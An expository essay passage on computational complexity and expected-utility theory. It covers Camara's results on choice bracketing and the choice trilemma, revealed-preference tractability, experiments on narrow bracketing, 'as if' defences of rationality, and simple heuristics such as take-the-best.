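The hospital needs one working generator, so expected utility is the probability that at least one works. That probability is the number of true conditions divided by four. The best purchase is the "yes" model of A, the "no" model of B and the "yes" model of C. Together these models cover all four kinds of weather, and the same answers make all four conditions true. The translation works for any list of conditions, and the menu is only slightly longer than the list. A tractable method for choosing the best generators would therefore also solve MAX 2-SAT tractably, which is impossible if P ≠ NP.

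The example also shows how narrow bracketing can lead to a bad choice. Considered alone, the "no" model of C looks better than the "yes" model, because it works in two kinds of weather instead of one. But a buyer who combines it with the "yes" model of A leaves the hospital without power in weather 2, whichever model of B they add.

Other utility functions need a more elaborate menu. If utility is the square of total output, two working generators count for 4 and one counts for only 1, so expected utility no longer tracks the number of true conditions. Camara repairs this by splitting each kind of weather into three equally likely parts:

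- In part one, a model pays √(2/3) if its answer makes either half of the condition true.
- In part two, a model pays 1 if its answer makes the first half false or the second half true.
- In part three, a model pays 1 if its answer makes the first half true or the second half false.

If both halves of the condition are true, the average squared total is (8/3 + 1 + 1)/3 = 14/9. If exactly one half is true, it is (2/3 + 4 + 0)/3, which is also 14/9. If neither is true, it is (0 + 1 + 1)/3 = 2/3. Every true condition now contributes the same amount, which is more than a false one contributes, so maximising expected utility again solves the puzzle. The full proof gives such a menu for every symmetric function that is not additively separable.

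### Limited connections between decisions

Many goals are not symmetric. Camara's example is a consumer who chooses a city to live in and whether to buy sunscreen and a winter coat. Sunscreen and coats do not affect each other's value directly, but the value of each depends on the city. The utility function is not additively separable, but the problem is still easy because the consumer can work out the best purchases for each city and then compare the cities. With 10 cities and 100 products that each come in five versions, this takes about 5,000 evaluations, although there are 10 × 5^100 combinations. Camara calls this method dynamic choice bracketing.

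To measure how much the decisions depend on one another, we can draw a dot for each decision and a line between two dots whenever the value of an option in one decision depends on the choice in the other. The consumer's drawing is a star with the city at its centre. We can then delete dots or merge two dots that share a line. The Hadwiger number is the most dots we can be left with such that every dot has a line to every other. It stays the same for the star however many products we add, but equals the number of decisions when every decision affects every other.

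Camara calls a utility function Hadwiger separable if this number grows no faster than the logarithm of the number of decisions. Camara proves that maximising expected utility on product menus is then tractable, though the procedure may use material prepared for a given number of decisions, such as the drawing itself. For symmetric functions, the drawing has either no lines or all possible lines, so Hadwiger separability reduces to additive separability.

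Camara's proof of the converse, that only Hadwiger-separable functions are tractable, assumed a version of the exponential-time hypothesis that also covers algorithms with a limited amount of prepared information. OpenAI's 2026 algorithm for 3-SAT, which needs no prepared information, refutes this version too, so the proof no longer supports the converse. A weaker result still follows from the conjecture that no polynomial-time method solves NP-hard problems even with such information (NP ⊄ P/poly). If the conjecture is true, the Hadwiger number of a tractable utility function cannot grow as fast as √n or any other fixed power of n. Camara's argument no longer settles whether a function is tractable if its Hadwiger number grows faster than log n but slower than every such power. The theorem about symmetric functions assumes only P ≠ NP, so the refutation does not affect it.

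### The choice trilemma

The cautious investor cannot tractably maximise the expected square root of total income. The investor could instead maximise something easier, such as expected income, or follow a procedure whose choices do not maximise any utility function. Camara compares these approaches by the fraction of the best possible result that each guarantees on every product menu.

Suppose there are 100 assets and 102 equally likely states of the economy. Each asset comes in two versions. The solo version pays 1 in a single state, which is different for each asset. The crowd version pays 1 in states 101 and 102 for every asset. Considered alone, the crowd version is better because it is twice as likely to pay. An investor who maximises any additively separable function that rises with income therefore chooses it every time, and receives 100 in two of the states and nothing in the rest.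 The expected square root of income is 2/102 × √100, or about 0.20. With one crowd version and 99 solo versions, the investor would receive 1 in each of 101 states, for an expected square root of 101/102, or about 0.99. Bracketing obtains about a fifth of what is possible, and about 2 per cent with 10,000 assets and 10,002 states.

A more sophisticated utility function could account for some connections between assets. But a tractable one must still treat a large set of assets separately, and Camara builds a similar trap out of those. So if NP ⊄ P/poly, every tractable rule that maximises some expected utility faces some menus on which the fraction it obtains of the investor's best result shrinks towards zero as the number of decisions grows. One step of Camara's proof uses the logarithmic limit on the Hadwiger number, but the weaker limit that still holds is enough for this conclusion.

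A simple procedure called the greedy algorithm avoids the trap. It goes through the assets in order and picks the version that adds most to the expected square root of income, given the choices so far and assuming all later assets pay nothing. For the first asset it picks the crowd version, which adds 2/102, over the solo version, which adds 1/102. A second crowd version would add only 2 × (√2 − 1)/102, or about 0.83/102, because it pays in the same two states, so the algorithm picks the solo version for the second asset and for the remaining 98. The result, one crowd version and 99 solo versions, is the best possible combination. The greedy algorithm does not always find the best combination, but Camara proves that it achieves at least half of the best possible result on every product menu if more income never makes the investor worse off and the objective has diminishing returns.

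No continuous utility function represents the greedy algorithm's choices. The algorithm settles the first asset before evaluating the others, so it would never trade a tiny loss on the first for a large gain on the others. The doctor who used average comfort only to break ties in average survival violated von Neumann and Morgenstern's continuity condition in the same way.

Dropping continuity from the definition of rationality would not remove the conflict, because other good procedures violate other conditions in that definition. For the hospital that needs one working generator, Camara describes a randomised algorithm that guarantees 1 − 1/e, or about 63 per cent, of the best expected result, but may choose differently when given the same menu twice. Another procedure runs both the greedy algorithm and any tractable rule that maximises a utility function, then keeps whichever result is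 better by the investor's own objective. It never does worse than that rule, and on some menus it does much better. However, it may choose one option over another from one menu and do the opposite from a different menu that contains both.

Camara calls this conflict the choice trilemma. For many objectives, a procedure can have any two of these properties but not all three: tractability, a guaranteed share of the best result, and choices that maximise some expected utility. If an adviser's choices don't maximise any expected utility, the adviser may be confused, but a procedure that serves the client well may also require such choices.

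### Purchases that always fit an easy function

Additive separability makes choice easy only because product menus have no budget. Suppose a camper has 10 dollars. A tent costs 6 dollars and is worth 30 points to them, while a stove and a lamp each cost 5 dollars and are worth 24 points. The tent offers the most points per dollar, but buying it leaves too little money for anything else, and the stove and lamp together are worth 48 points. Choosing the most valuable set of items within a limit is the knapsack problem, which is NP-hard. If shoppers face knapsack problems, the theory that they maximise utility seems to require too much computation of them.

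Echenique, Golovin and Wierman (2010) conclude in *A Revealed Preference Approach to Computational Complexity in Economics* that any record of purchases that fits a utility-maximising consumer also fits one whose utility function is tractable to maximise. Requiring tractability therefore doesn't change which records the theory allows. As they put it in *Complexity and economics* (2011), behaving in a way that fits some utility function is easier than solving the optimisation problem that economists use to describe the behaviour.

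When a shopper can buy goods in any fraction, Afriat's formula gives a utility function that linear programming can maximise within a budget in polynomial time. The function can be hard to maximise when goods come only in whole units. If the formula is based on a single observed purchase, it values each bundle at its cost at the old prices, minus a constant, so finding the best affordable bundle at new prices is a knapsack problem.

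When goods come only in whole units, we can use a different utility function. We first give each recorded bundle a score consistent with the shopper's revealed preferences. We can do this because the record contains no contradictory cycle. The empty bundle gets the lowest score. Any other bundle gets the score of the highest-scoring recorded bundle it contains, plus a small bonus for its remaining contents. The bonus gives priority to extra units of one good, then to extra units of the next, and so on, and is always smaller than the gap between any two different scores.

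This function is easy to maximise. The shopper takes each recorded bundle they can afford, spends any leftover money on as many units as possible of the first good, then of the second, and compares the resulting bundles. 200 recorded purchases give at most 201 candidates, including the empty bundle.

The function is also consistent with the shopper's recorded purchases. Suppose that when the shopper bought x, they could have afforded a bundle y that contains an earlier purchase z. They could also have afforded z, so they revealed a preference for x over z, and x scores at least as high as z. If y contains more than z, z would have cost less than x. The preference for x over z is then strict, and the bonus for the extra goods in y is too small to raise y's score to x's.

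The shopper bought four of the cheaper fruit and one of the more expensive fruit at each of two sets of prices. The utility function can give both recorded bundles the same score. If apples now cost 1, pears cost 3 and the shopper has 7 to spend, the only recorded bundle they can afford is (4,1), which costs exactly 7. The shopper's rule would also choose this bundle, although it compares prices, while the function uses recorded purchases.

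The result does not contradict Camara's. Echenique, Golovin and Wierman start with a finite record and can choose any function that fits it, including one that is easy to maximise. In Camara's model, the agent's choices on all two-option menus have already fixed the function, and Camara asks whether the agent could maximise that same function on every product menu. Camara also points out that a tractable agent can make any choices at all on a finite list of menus, because a program can store the answers, as the lookup adviser's binder does. No finite record could therefore prove that an agent maximises an intractable function.

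### What people do with linked decisions

Psychologists found evidence of narrow bracketing long before Camara offered a computational reason for it. In a 1981 experiment, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to make two choices together. One was between a sure gain of $240 and a 25 per cent chance of gaining $1,000. The other was between a sure loss of $750 and a 75 per cent chance of losing $1,000. Seventy-three per cent took the sure gain and the risky loss. Together these give a 25 per cent chance of winning $240 and a 75 per cent chance of losing $760. The options they rejected give a 25 per cent chance of winning $250 and a 75 per cent chance of losing $750, which is better by $10 in either case. When the researchers showed people the combined gambles, everyone chose the better one.

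That experiment shows that people fail to consider the choices jointly, but not that they consider each one in isolation. In *Revealing choice bracketing*, Ellis and Freeman (2024) designed tests that could refute either description. Students at two Canadian laboratories completed five rounds, each with one or two parts, and were paid for one randomly chosen round. In one experiment, 99 participants divided tokens between an asset that paid if a die showed 1 to 3 and another that paid if it showed 4 to 6. In a second, 102 participants divided tokens between two strangers. In a third, participants bought imaginary apples and oranges, using a table that listed how much money each final bundle would earn.

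In one round of the asset experiment, participants had 10 tokens worth $1 each in asset A or $1.20 each in asset B, and another 16 tokens worth $1 each in either. Someone who splits both sets evenly gets $13 if A pays and $14 if B pays. Putting all of the first 10 tokens into B and 13 of the other 16 into A gives $13 if A pays and $15 if B pays. Anyone who considers both sets together and prefers more money should therefore put all the tokens from at least one set into a single asset. Ellis and Freeman tested this in two rounds and counted participants as passing if their choices were within one token of this pattern. Only 8 of the 99 participants in the asset experiment passed in both rounds, as did 12 of the 102 in the experiment with strangers.

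To test narrow bracketing, the experimenters repeated some parts, either alone or paired with a different part. A narrow bracketer should choose the same split each time. With the same one-token margin of error, 44 of the 99 participants and 54 of the 102 passed every comparison. Someone choosing at random would have a 0.4 per cent chance of passing. Across the three experiments, 40 to 43 per cent of participants were consistent with narrow bracketing on the full set of tests, and 0 to 16 per cent with considering the parts jointly. Some descriptions allow more patterns of choice than others, so Ellis and Freeman also adjusted for this difference. After the adjustment, narrow bracketing best described 74 per cent of participants.

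These results agree with Camara's theorem. A narrow bracketer in the asset experiment maximises a utility function, but the function treats money from each part as a separate good, so it may rank a payoff of $13 or $14 above a payoff of $13 or $15. Camara notes that the utility functions that represent bracketing may not treat dollars as interchangeable.

But the experiments do not show that computational limits cause the bracketing. The round with 10 and 16 tokens has only 11 × 17 = 187 combinations, and a little arithmetic is enough to find one better than the even split. People may carry over a habit that works well when they have hundreds of decisions to make, or they may not realise that the parts interact. Ellis and Freeman mention both a wish to simplify and a lack of awareness as possible reasons, but their design does not distinguish between the two.

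In *How Humans Solve Complex Problems* (2016), Murawski and Bossaerts gave people knapsack problems, in which they had to choose the most valuable set of items within a weight limit. Participants did worse on problems that are also harder for computers, and only a minority found the best set. Those who found it often seemed not to realise they had. This makes sense, because checking that no other set is better is much harder than checking that a set fits the limit.

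Bossaerts, Yadav and Murawski (2018), in *Uncertainty and computational complexity*, conclude from such evidence that complexity theory applies to human choice, and that people cannot maximise expected utility in most situations. They exaggerate in one illustration, writing that ranking the 1,024 subsets of ten goods could take 102,247,563 comparisons. That figure is the number of ways to rank ten items with ties allowed. Comparing every pair of subsets would take only 523,776 comparisons, and a shopper who just wants the best subset needs 1,023. Their point is stronger for larger problems, since 40 goods have about 1.1 trillion subsets and a typical American supermarket stocks more than 40,000 items.

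The difficulty of maximising utility may also affect whole markets. *How Computational Complexity Can Restore General Equilibrium in Markets with Indivisible Goods*, by Bossaerts, Ioannidis and colleagues, describes an equilibrium in which prices make shoppers' budget problems hard. Shoppers with identical preferences demand different goods because they put different amounts of effort into solving these problems. Computational limits could therefore influence what people buy, even though requiring a single consumer's problem to be tractable does not rule out any consistent record of their purchases.

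### One decision with evidence that is hard to interpret

Camara's agent has many decisions to make but knows what each option does in every state. *On the Complexity of Bayesian Signal Processing* (Liu, 2026) shows that a single decision between a few options can be intractable when the agent has to work out the probabilities from evidence.

Suppose a patient is equally likely to have condition A or condition B, and the doctor assigns these utilities:

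| Treatment | Condition A | Condition B |
|---|---|---|
| Surgery | 10 | 4 |
| Drugs | 6 | 8 |

Suppose surgery is better if condition A is more likely than condition B, and a diagnostic program prints "positive" or "negative". The doctor has the program's code, so she knows exactly how it produces its result, but she has no table of how often it prints "positive" for each condition. Bayes' rule requires those frequencies to convert the result into probabilities for A and B.

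A simplified version of Liu's proof shows why the actions with the highest expected utility can be hard to find. Suppose that under condition B the program tosses a fair coin and prints "positive" on heads. Under condition A it sets the variables of a long logical formula at random and prints "positive" if the formula is true. After a positive result, A is more likely than B exactly when more than half of all possible settings make the formula true. Deciding whether this holds for any given formula is at least as hard as any NP problem, and probably harder. Assuming P ≠ PP, Liu proves that no tractable procedure always picks the action with the highest expected utility, unless one action is best in every state. PP is the class of problems that a tractable procedure can turn into majority questions of this kind, and P ≠ PP is a weaker assumption than P ≠ NP.

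Settling for a good choice instead of the best one does not help much. A doctor who ignores the program and always prescribes drugs gets at least 60 per cent of the highest achievable utility, since drugs score 6 in condition A, where the best score is 10, and 8 in condition B, where the best score is 8. If P ≠ NP, no tractable deterministic procedure can guarantee more than 60 per cent after every result of every such program, even if the program has only two results.

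The problem is easier if the doctor only needs to do well on average. The doctor can run the program many times for each condition, count how often it prints the result in question, and use the counts to choose the treatment with the highest estimated expected utility. Liu proves that, with high probability, this method comes within any fixed margin of the best average utility, as long as the number of different results the program can print is not too large. If that number can grow exponentially, doing even modestly better than ignoring the evidence is intractable, under an assumption that the security of several encryption systems also depends on.

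Additive separability doesn't help this doctor, who has only one decision to make. The difficulty in Liu's model comes from the evidence rather than from the number of combinations, as in Camara's.

### Whether the worst cases matter

These hardness results, like the one for the travelling-salesman problem, all concern the worst case. A tractable procedure might fail on very few menus or diagnostic programs. Liu accepts that some kinds of evidence may be easy to process, and suggests studying how often hard cases arise.

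In *Tractable Choice*, Camara answers the objection to worst-case analysis with an example. Suppose an algorithm finds the best option within a minute on 99 per cent of menus but takes a year on the rest. A sensible person might run it for a minute and, if it has not finished, choose something else. This procedure is tractable, but it does not maximise expected utility, which requires the best choice on every menu. Camara concludes that anyone who objects to worst-case analysis should also object to the standard definition of rationality, because it is equally strict.

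The reply is correct about the definitions, but it weakens the prediction that people will bracket their decisions. If the cautious investor can find the best portfolio on 99 per cent of menus, we have no reason to expect narrow bracketing on those menus. The theorem implies only that the investor will sometimes fall short. Camara acknowledges that maximising expected utility might be tractable on the menus that matter for a particular economic model, and recommends that economists check this. Camara also asks why we should assume people optimise on those menus if we know they fail on others. One answer is that we can test whether they do, as Ellis and Freeman did for bracketing.

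Another objection is that people are not Turing machines. Camara answers that the theorems do not require them to be. If someone could reliably make choices that the theory classes as intractable, we could translate logic puzzles into menus, as with the hospital's generators, and read the solutions off that person's choices. Finding such a person would be a remarkable discovery.

How often hard cases arise may also depend on who sets the options. Camara imagines a holding company that could state each subsidiary's expected profits plainly, but instead tells investors that profits will be high if a certain travelling-salesman problem has a sufficiently short route. Liu similarly suggests that someone with information to disclose might deliberately make it hard to interpret. A seller who profits from customers' mistakes has a motive to make their choices as hard as possible, whereas the cases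 doctors face are not chosen for their difficulty.

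## Whether it is enough to behave as if maximising

Many economists would not be troubled by these hardness results, because they claim only that people behave as if they calculated expected utilities. Milton Friedman (1953) gave the best-known defence of such claims in *The Methodology of Positive Economics*, and psychologists later used a similar defence to answer the objection that maximising is intractable.

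### The billiard player and the bird

An expert billiard player makes difficult shots without solving any equations. Friedman argues that we could predict the shots very well by supposing that the player knows the formulas for the best directions, judges the angles exactly and calculates very quickly. If asked how they choose a shot, the player might say they just figure it out, and then rub a rabbit's foot for luck. Friedman considers that answer irrelevant because the hypothesis is about the shots. We trust the hypothesis because a player who couldn't reach much the same results by some means would not be an expert.

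Friedman also suggests that the leaves on a tree grow as if each one sought the most sunlight. More leaves survive where there is more sun, which produces this pattern without any deliberation. Firms go through a similar selection. A firm grows if its habits happen to bring high returns and loses money if they don't, so Friedman expects firms to behave as if they maximised expected returns.

A hypothesis can still fail under this defence. The formula for the distance a body falls in a vacuum, ½gt², works well for a compact ball dropped from a roof but badly for a feather. The air pressure is about 15 pounds per square inch in both cases, so we can't tell where the formula works from the fact alone that air is not a vacuum. Friedman concludes that part of a hypothesis is a statement of the circumstances in which it works.

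Chater and Oaksford (2000), in *The Rational Analysis of Mind and Behavior*, defend a method that the psychologist John Anderson introduced. A researcher using it specifies the goals of a mental capacity, models its environment, makes minimal assumptions about computational limits, derives the best behaviour and compares it with what people do.

One of Chater and Oaksford's examples is an experiment with four cards marked A, K, 2 and 7. Each card has a letter on one side and a number on the other, and people choose which cards to turn over to test the rule that a card with a vowel has an even number on the back. Only a vowel with an odd number could refute the rule, so the logically correct choice is the A and the 7. In the results they cite, 4 per cent of people chose those two cards, while 46 per cent chose the A and the 2.

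Chater and Oaksford explain this by assuming that people look for the most informative cards and treat the rule like an everyday one about uncommon things, such as "ravens are black". Suppose one card in ten has a vowel, one in five has an even number, and it is equally likely that the rule is true or that letters and numbers are unrelated. On average, turning over the A then yields 0.61 bits of information, the 2 yields 0.15, the 7 yields 0.05 and the K yields 0.01, where one bit settles a yes-or-no question whose answers are equally likely. People also choose the A most often, followed by the 2, the 7 and the K, though presumably without doing this calculation.

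In *Ten years of the rational analysis of cognition*, Chater and Oaksford call an explanation of this kind purposive, because it identifies the problem that a behaviour solves. A mechanistic explanation describes the behaviour's internal causes. We can know that the heart's function is to pump blood without knowing how its muscle contracts.

Chater and Oaksford accept that the best behaviour is often intractable to calculate, but reply that the function describing it is "an explanatory tool, not part of an agent's cognitive equipment". In an analogy they take from Marr, aerodynamics helps explain why birds can fly, but birds know no aerodynamics, and the difficulty of aerodynamic calculations doesn't stop them flying. People likewise need successful algorithms, but don't need to be able to show that the algorithms are successful.

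This is a good answer to the objection that people don't do the calculations. NP-hardness raises another difficulty, because if P ≠ NP, no tractable procedure gives the right output for every input, even if it works nothing like those calculations. Van Rooij and colleagues therefore consider five possible meanings of "as if" and argue that none removes the difficulty.

### Physical processes and unconscious computation

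One could take the bird analogy to mean that people produce the outputs of an intractable function without computing at all. Some researchers have claimed that soap film does this for the Steiner tree problem, the NP-hard problem of finding the shortest network that connects a set of points. Van Rooij and colleagues reply that such claims have never held up. Soap film can settle into a network that no small change would shorten, even when a very different network would be shorter.

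They add that even quantum computers cannot compute NP-hard functions in polynomial time. This is unproven, but nobody has found a fast quantum method, so a theorist who claims that the brain can compute these functions quickly would have to explain how. Chater and Oaksford probably wouldn't want to make that claim, since they write that people use algorithms.

NP-hardness applies to unconscious algorithms as much as to conscious ones. Some psychologists propose that the mind draws random samples from its model of the world, and they cite theorems showing that the results converge on the rational answer if the number of samples is unlimited. But people have time for only a limited number. Simulations of these processes often run quickly and give good answers. Van Rooij and colleagues explain that this can happen only on inputs for which the problem is easy, whereas the theory covers hard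 inputs too.

They also insist that no future discovery could supply a tractable algorithm for an NP-hard function. This is true only if P ≠ NP, which RMF24's *AI i P kontra NP. Stawką bezpieczeństwo szyfrowania na świecie* describes as the dominant view among computer scientists. Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026) reports that Scott Aaronson feels for the first time that a proof may be near.

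### Answers prepared in advance

Evolution or long practice might have done the computation beforehand. If evolution settled which function an animal should compute, the animal still has to compute it in each new situation. If evolution stored the right answer for every situation, the animal is like the lookup adviser. Van Rooij and colleagues accept that stored answers would avoid the problem, but most mental capacities would need far too many of them. For example, people understand sentences that nobody has spoken before, and the number of such possible sentences is unlimited.

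Evolution might instead have stored a modest amount of information for each problem size and left the rest to calculation. This would not make an NP-hard problem tractable if NP ⊄ P/poly, the conjecture Camara also relies on.

Chater and Oaksford concede that highly flexible behaviour requires calculation at the time, and they give vision as an example. One leading theory holds that the visual system looks for the simplest arrangement of what it sees, and another holds that it looks for the most likely one. Both searches are intractable, so they conclude that the visual system can only approximate the best answer.

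### Heuristics that give different answers

People might use a heuristic, a simple procedure that ignores some of the available information and may miss the best option. Van Rooij and colleagues object that theorists make two incompatible predictions if they claim both that people compute a function and that people use a heuristic for it.

The buyer who chose each of the hospital's generators separately left the hospital without power in one kind of weather. Someone maximising the probability of having power would not have done this. An observer who explains the buyer's choices by narrow bracketing should therefore stop describing the buyer as maximising that probability.

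*Intractability and the use of heuristics in psychological explanations* (van Rooij, Wright and Wareham, 2010) shows that if P ≠ NP, a tractable heuristic for an NP-hard function must be wrong on infinitely many inputs. If it were wrong on only finitely many, we could list those inputs with their correct answers, check the list first and use the heuristic for everything else. Checking a fixed list takes limited time, so this procedure would be tractable and always right. The result counts against a theorist who might reply that the heuristic is rarely wrong.

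Adding more heuristics doesn't help. Suppose the buyer had a finite set of tractable heuristics and, for every menu, at least one of them found a best purchase. The buyer could run them all, calculate the probability of having power with each suggested purchase, and choose the purchase with the highest probability. This would always find a best purchase in polynomial time, so no such set exists if P ≠ NP.

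### Approximation with a guarantee

A theorist can say more than "people use heuristics" by putting a limit on how far people's choices fall short of the best one. Kwisthout and van Rooij's *Bridging the gap between theory and practice of approximate Bayesian inference* distinguishes three ways a choice can be close to the best one. It may be almost as good, it may resemble the best choice, or it may be very likely to be the best choice.

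Whether a tractable method can guarantee a nearly optimal value depends on the problem. For the camper's knapsack problem, a tractable method can guarantee 99 per cent of the best value, or any other fixed fraction below 100 per cent. If P ≠ NP, no tractable method can guarantee any fixed fraction for the problem of finding the largest group of Facebook users who are all friends with each other. Van Rooij and colleagues regard functions with a tractable approximation as exceptions. But Camara's greedy algorithm guarantees half of the best result for a large class of objectives with diminishing returns.

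Even when such a guarantee exists, it may be of little use for predicting what an agent will choose. In the hospital example, all eight possible purchases provide power in at least two of the four kinds of weather. Each therefore achieves at least half of the best result, so a theory that the buyer will do at least that well doesn't rule out any of them.

A guarantee that the choice resembles the best one would let us predict more, but it is too strong a requirement for many problems. Suppose a tractable method for buying 30 generators always produced a purchase that differed from a best one in at most two generators. We could then find a best purchase by trying all 1 + 30 + 435 = 466 purchases that differ from the method's answer in at most two places. The same argument works for any fixed number of differences, so van Rooij and colleagues conclude that no tractable method can offer such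 a guarantee if P ≠ NP.

A tractable method also couldn't have a good chance of finding the best purchase on every menu. If it did, we could run it many times and keep the best result, which would almost certainly be the best purchase. Van Rooij and colleagues note that this is impossible for any NP-hard function, assuming that random choices don't make such functions tractable.

### Restricting the inputs

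Van Rooij and colleagues nevertheless support rational analysis. They want psychologists to check whether the function they derive is tractable and revise it if it isn't. Psychologists could, for example, replace it with the function that a proposed heuristic actually computes. The heuristic is then an exact procedure for the new function, so both give the same predictions.

We could instead require a choice that is merely good enough, but finding one can be just as hard as finding the best. Suppose the hospital requires power in at least k kinds of weather and will accept any purchase that provides it. If a procedure could find such a purchase for any k whenever one existed, we could use it to find the best purchase by raising k one step at a time until the procedure failed.

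Restricting the inputs can work better. Suppose that, as in the hospital example, at most two of the available models work in each kind of weather. A tractable method can then determine whether any purchase keeps the power on in all weather. If three models may work in each kind of weather, this becomes the NP-hard problem 3-SAT. Even with the limit of two, finding the best purchase is NP-hard when no purchase covers all weather. Van Rooij and colleagues note that the problem becomes tractable when this limit is combined with a fairly low standard of "good enough".

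In their later paper, van Rooij and colleagues reinterpret the bird analogy along these lines. Birds fly well in ordinary wind but not in a violent storm, so an explanation of their flight has to specify the conditions in which they can fly. Likewise, a mental capacity may handle the inputs people normally meet even though nothing could handle every possible input. We can then say that people behave as if they computed the general function, because the restricted function they do compute agrees with it throughout the normal range. Outside that range, their behaviour must depart from the general function on infinitely many inputs.

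The restriction often limits one feature of the input but not its overall size. Suppose a procedure takes 2^k × n² steps, where n is the size of the input and k is the number of factors the agent must consider together. With n = 1,000 and a billion steps a second, the procedure takes about a second if k is 10 but 35 years if k is 40. A psychologist who proposes that people use this procedure should expect them to manage large problems with few linked factors and to fail when there are many.

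Kwisthout and van Rooij work through a case that needs both a restriction and an approximation. Suppose a doctor has a patient's test results but doesn't know other relevant facts, such as what the patient has eaten. The task is to find the diagnosis that is most probable under the most ways of filling in the missing facts. The doctor could fill them in at random, note the most probable diagnosis, repeat several times and take a majority vote.

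If 90 per cent of the ways of filling in the missing facts favour the same diagnosis, a majority vote of five samples gives that diagnosis 99 per cent of the time. If 51 per cent favour one diagnosis and 49 per cent another, the doctor needs more than 13,000 samples to be equally reliable, and in the worst cases the number grows exponentially with the number of missing facts. Kwisthout and van Rooij show that sampling is tractable if the missing facts rarely change the diagnosis, each fact has few possible values, and most facts are linked only to a few others nearby. Finding the answer with certainty remains intractable even then.

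Anyone who relies on such conditions should have evidence that they hold in practice. Otherwise a theorist could defend any function by calling an input abnormal whenever the function fails on it. Kwisthout and van Rooij also ask for this evidence, but have only indirect support in their own example. They argue that people probably learn mostly local links because learners who allow too many links fit accidental patterns in their data. They know of no study confirming that missing facts rarely affect people's conclusions.

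### Functions that summarise or judge choices

All of these arguments concern an agent that must handle an open-ended range of inputs. A heuristic's infinitely many mistakes might all occur on menus larger than anyone will ever face. NP-hardness is therefore no objection to using a utility function to summarise the foundation's 200 rounds, or to using expected information to explain how people choose among four cards. It becomes a problem when a theorist claims that the same function describes what the agent would do on menus of any size.

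Friedman requires a hypothesis to include the circumstances in which it works, and van Rooij and colleagues ask for something similar. They add a way to find some of those circumstances without waiting for predictions to fail. Physicists can use a theory of air resistance to work out why the simple formula suits a ball better than a feather. Similarly, proofs of tractability could help psychologists work out where people can be expected to stop behaving like maximisers.

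Market selection supports a weaker conclusion than Friedman draws. A firm survives by doing better than its rivals, so if no firm can find the best combination of hundreds of linked decisions, the survivors may all fall well short of it.

An intractable function can also serve as a standard for judging choices. We can easily calculate the probability of having power with each of two purchases and tell a buyer which is better, even if neither we nor the buyer could find the best purchase. But we often can't say how far the better one falls short of the maximum, and it would be unfair to call the buyer irrational for missing a purchase that no usable procedure would have found.

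A defender might call the function an idealisation, like a physicist's frictionless surface. Van Rooij and colleagues accept idealisations that real agents can approximate, but argue that if even the approximation is intractable, the theorist has misdescribed what the agent can do.

A more modest, instrumentalist reply is that psychologists may not yet know which function people compute, so an intractable one could be a useful working hypothesis. Van Rooij and colleagues agree, and add that asking when such a function becomes tractable can lead to better hypotheses about the one people do compute. They reject only the idea that "as if" makes intractability permanently irrelevant, because an explanation must eventually identify a function that people can compute.

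*On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* calls this requirement the tractable cognition thesis and applies it to moral behaviour. If people act well by reasoning about causes or about what others will do, a theory of that reasoning has to describe problems that people could solve. A utility function that fits a wise doctor's decisions could explain how the doctor decides only if it met the same requirement.

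Friedman might reply that economists need predictions, not an account of how people reach their choices. But to predict which of 2^100 combinations a maximiser will choose, an economist generally has to solve the same problem as the agent. Some predictions don't require this, such as the prediction that a shopper's purchases will contain no contradictory cycles, but real purchase records often contradict that prediction.

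## Simple rules that fit their environment

*Homo Heuristicus*, by Gigerenzer and Brighton, reports experiments in which players relied on simple rules to catch high balls. An outfielder nevertheless seems to behave as if solving equations, like Friedman's billiard player, since the ball's path depends on its speed, angle and spin and on the wind. The simplest rule is the gaze heuristic: the player looks at the ball, starts running, and adjusts their speed so that the angle of their gaze stays constant. A player who does this ends up where the ball comes down without working out where that is. The rule works only once the ball is high in the air. If the ball is still near the start of its flight, the player should instead run so that its image rises at a constant rate.

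The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer and his colleagues use such rules to explain much of human judgement. *Précis of Simple heuristics that make us smart* (Todd and Gigerenzer, 2000) calls a heuristic ecologically rational to the degree that it is adapted to the structure of an environment. On this view, no procedure is rational or irrational in itself. Hertwig, Leuker and colleagues write in *Studies in Ecological Rationality* that a procedure's success depends on how well it fits the environment.

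Todd and Gigerenzer judge an agent's choices by how accurate they are, how quickly the agent makes them and how little information they require. Representation theorems such as von Neumann and Morgenstern's use a different test, which is whether the choices are consistent with one another.

For example, a doctor may have to decide whether a heart attack patient is at high risk. The statistician Leo Breiman and his colleagues designed a procedure with at most three questions for this decision. If the patient's systolic blood pressure has fallen below 91, the risk is high. If not, and the patient is younger than 62.5, the risk is low. For an older patient, the risk is high if the heart is beating abnormally fast, and otherwise the risk is low. The procedure ignores most of the available measurements and treats a patient of 63 like one of 90, yet it classified patients more accurately than some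 complex statistical methods.

### Take-the-best and the sum that represents it

The best-known heuristic in this research is take-the-best, which infers which of two objects has more of something, such as which of two cities has more people. It uses cues, which are yes-or-no facts such as whether a city has a football team in the top league. The validity of a cue is the share of correct answers it gives when it distinguishes the two objects. If exactly one city has a top-league team in 100 pairs of cities, and that city is the larger one in 87 of them, the cue's validity is 0.87. Take-the-best has three steps:

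1. Look up the cues one at a time, in order of validity.
2. Stop at the first cue that one object has and the other lacks.
3. Choose the object that has it.

Suppose the cues, from most to least valid, are a top-league team, an exhibition centre and a university. City A has only the team, written (1,0,0), and City B has only the exhibition centre and the university, written (0,1,1). Take-the-best picks A from the first cue alone and doesn't check the other two, which both favour B.

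Giving the cues weights of 4, 2 and 1 and adding up the weights of the cues each city has leads to the same answer, since A scores 4 and B scores 2 + 1 = 3. The sum agrees with take-the-best on every other pair too, because each weight is larger than the sum of the weights after it. The city that has the first cue on which the two differ therefore scores higher, even if only the other city has the later cues. With weights of 3, 2 and 2, however, B would win by 4 to 3.

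The weighted sum therefore represents take-the-best. The rule is lexicographic, like that of the doctor who compared survival first and used comfort only to break ties. Debreu proved that lexicographic preferences may have no utility function, but his proof does not apply here because three yes-or-no cues allow only eight kinds of city.

The sum leaves out how take-the-best searches for cues and when it stops. Adding up the scores of A and B requires all six facts about them, whereas take-the-best requires two. Of the 28 possible pairs of different kinds of city, the first cue settles 16, the second 8 and the third 4, so take-the-best looks up an average of 1.6 cues per pair.

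Choices alone can't show whether someone is using take-the-best or adding up scores, but the order in which they look up facts and their response times can. In experiments where people have to look up the facts, someone using take-the-best should compare both cities on one cue before moving to the next, while someone adding up scores would tend to look up everything about one city first. Todd and Gigerenzer found cue-by-cue comparison in some laboratory studies, especially under time pressure, but many participants seemed to use more complex strategies or were hard to classify. Gigerenzer and Brighton cite a later study by Robert Nosofsky and Bryan Bergert in which most participants' response times matched the predictions of take-the-best.

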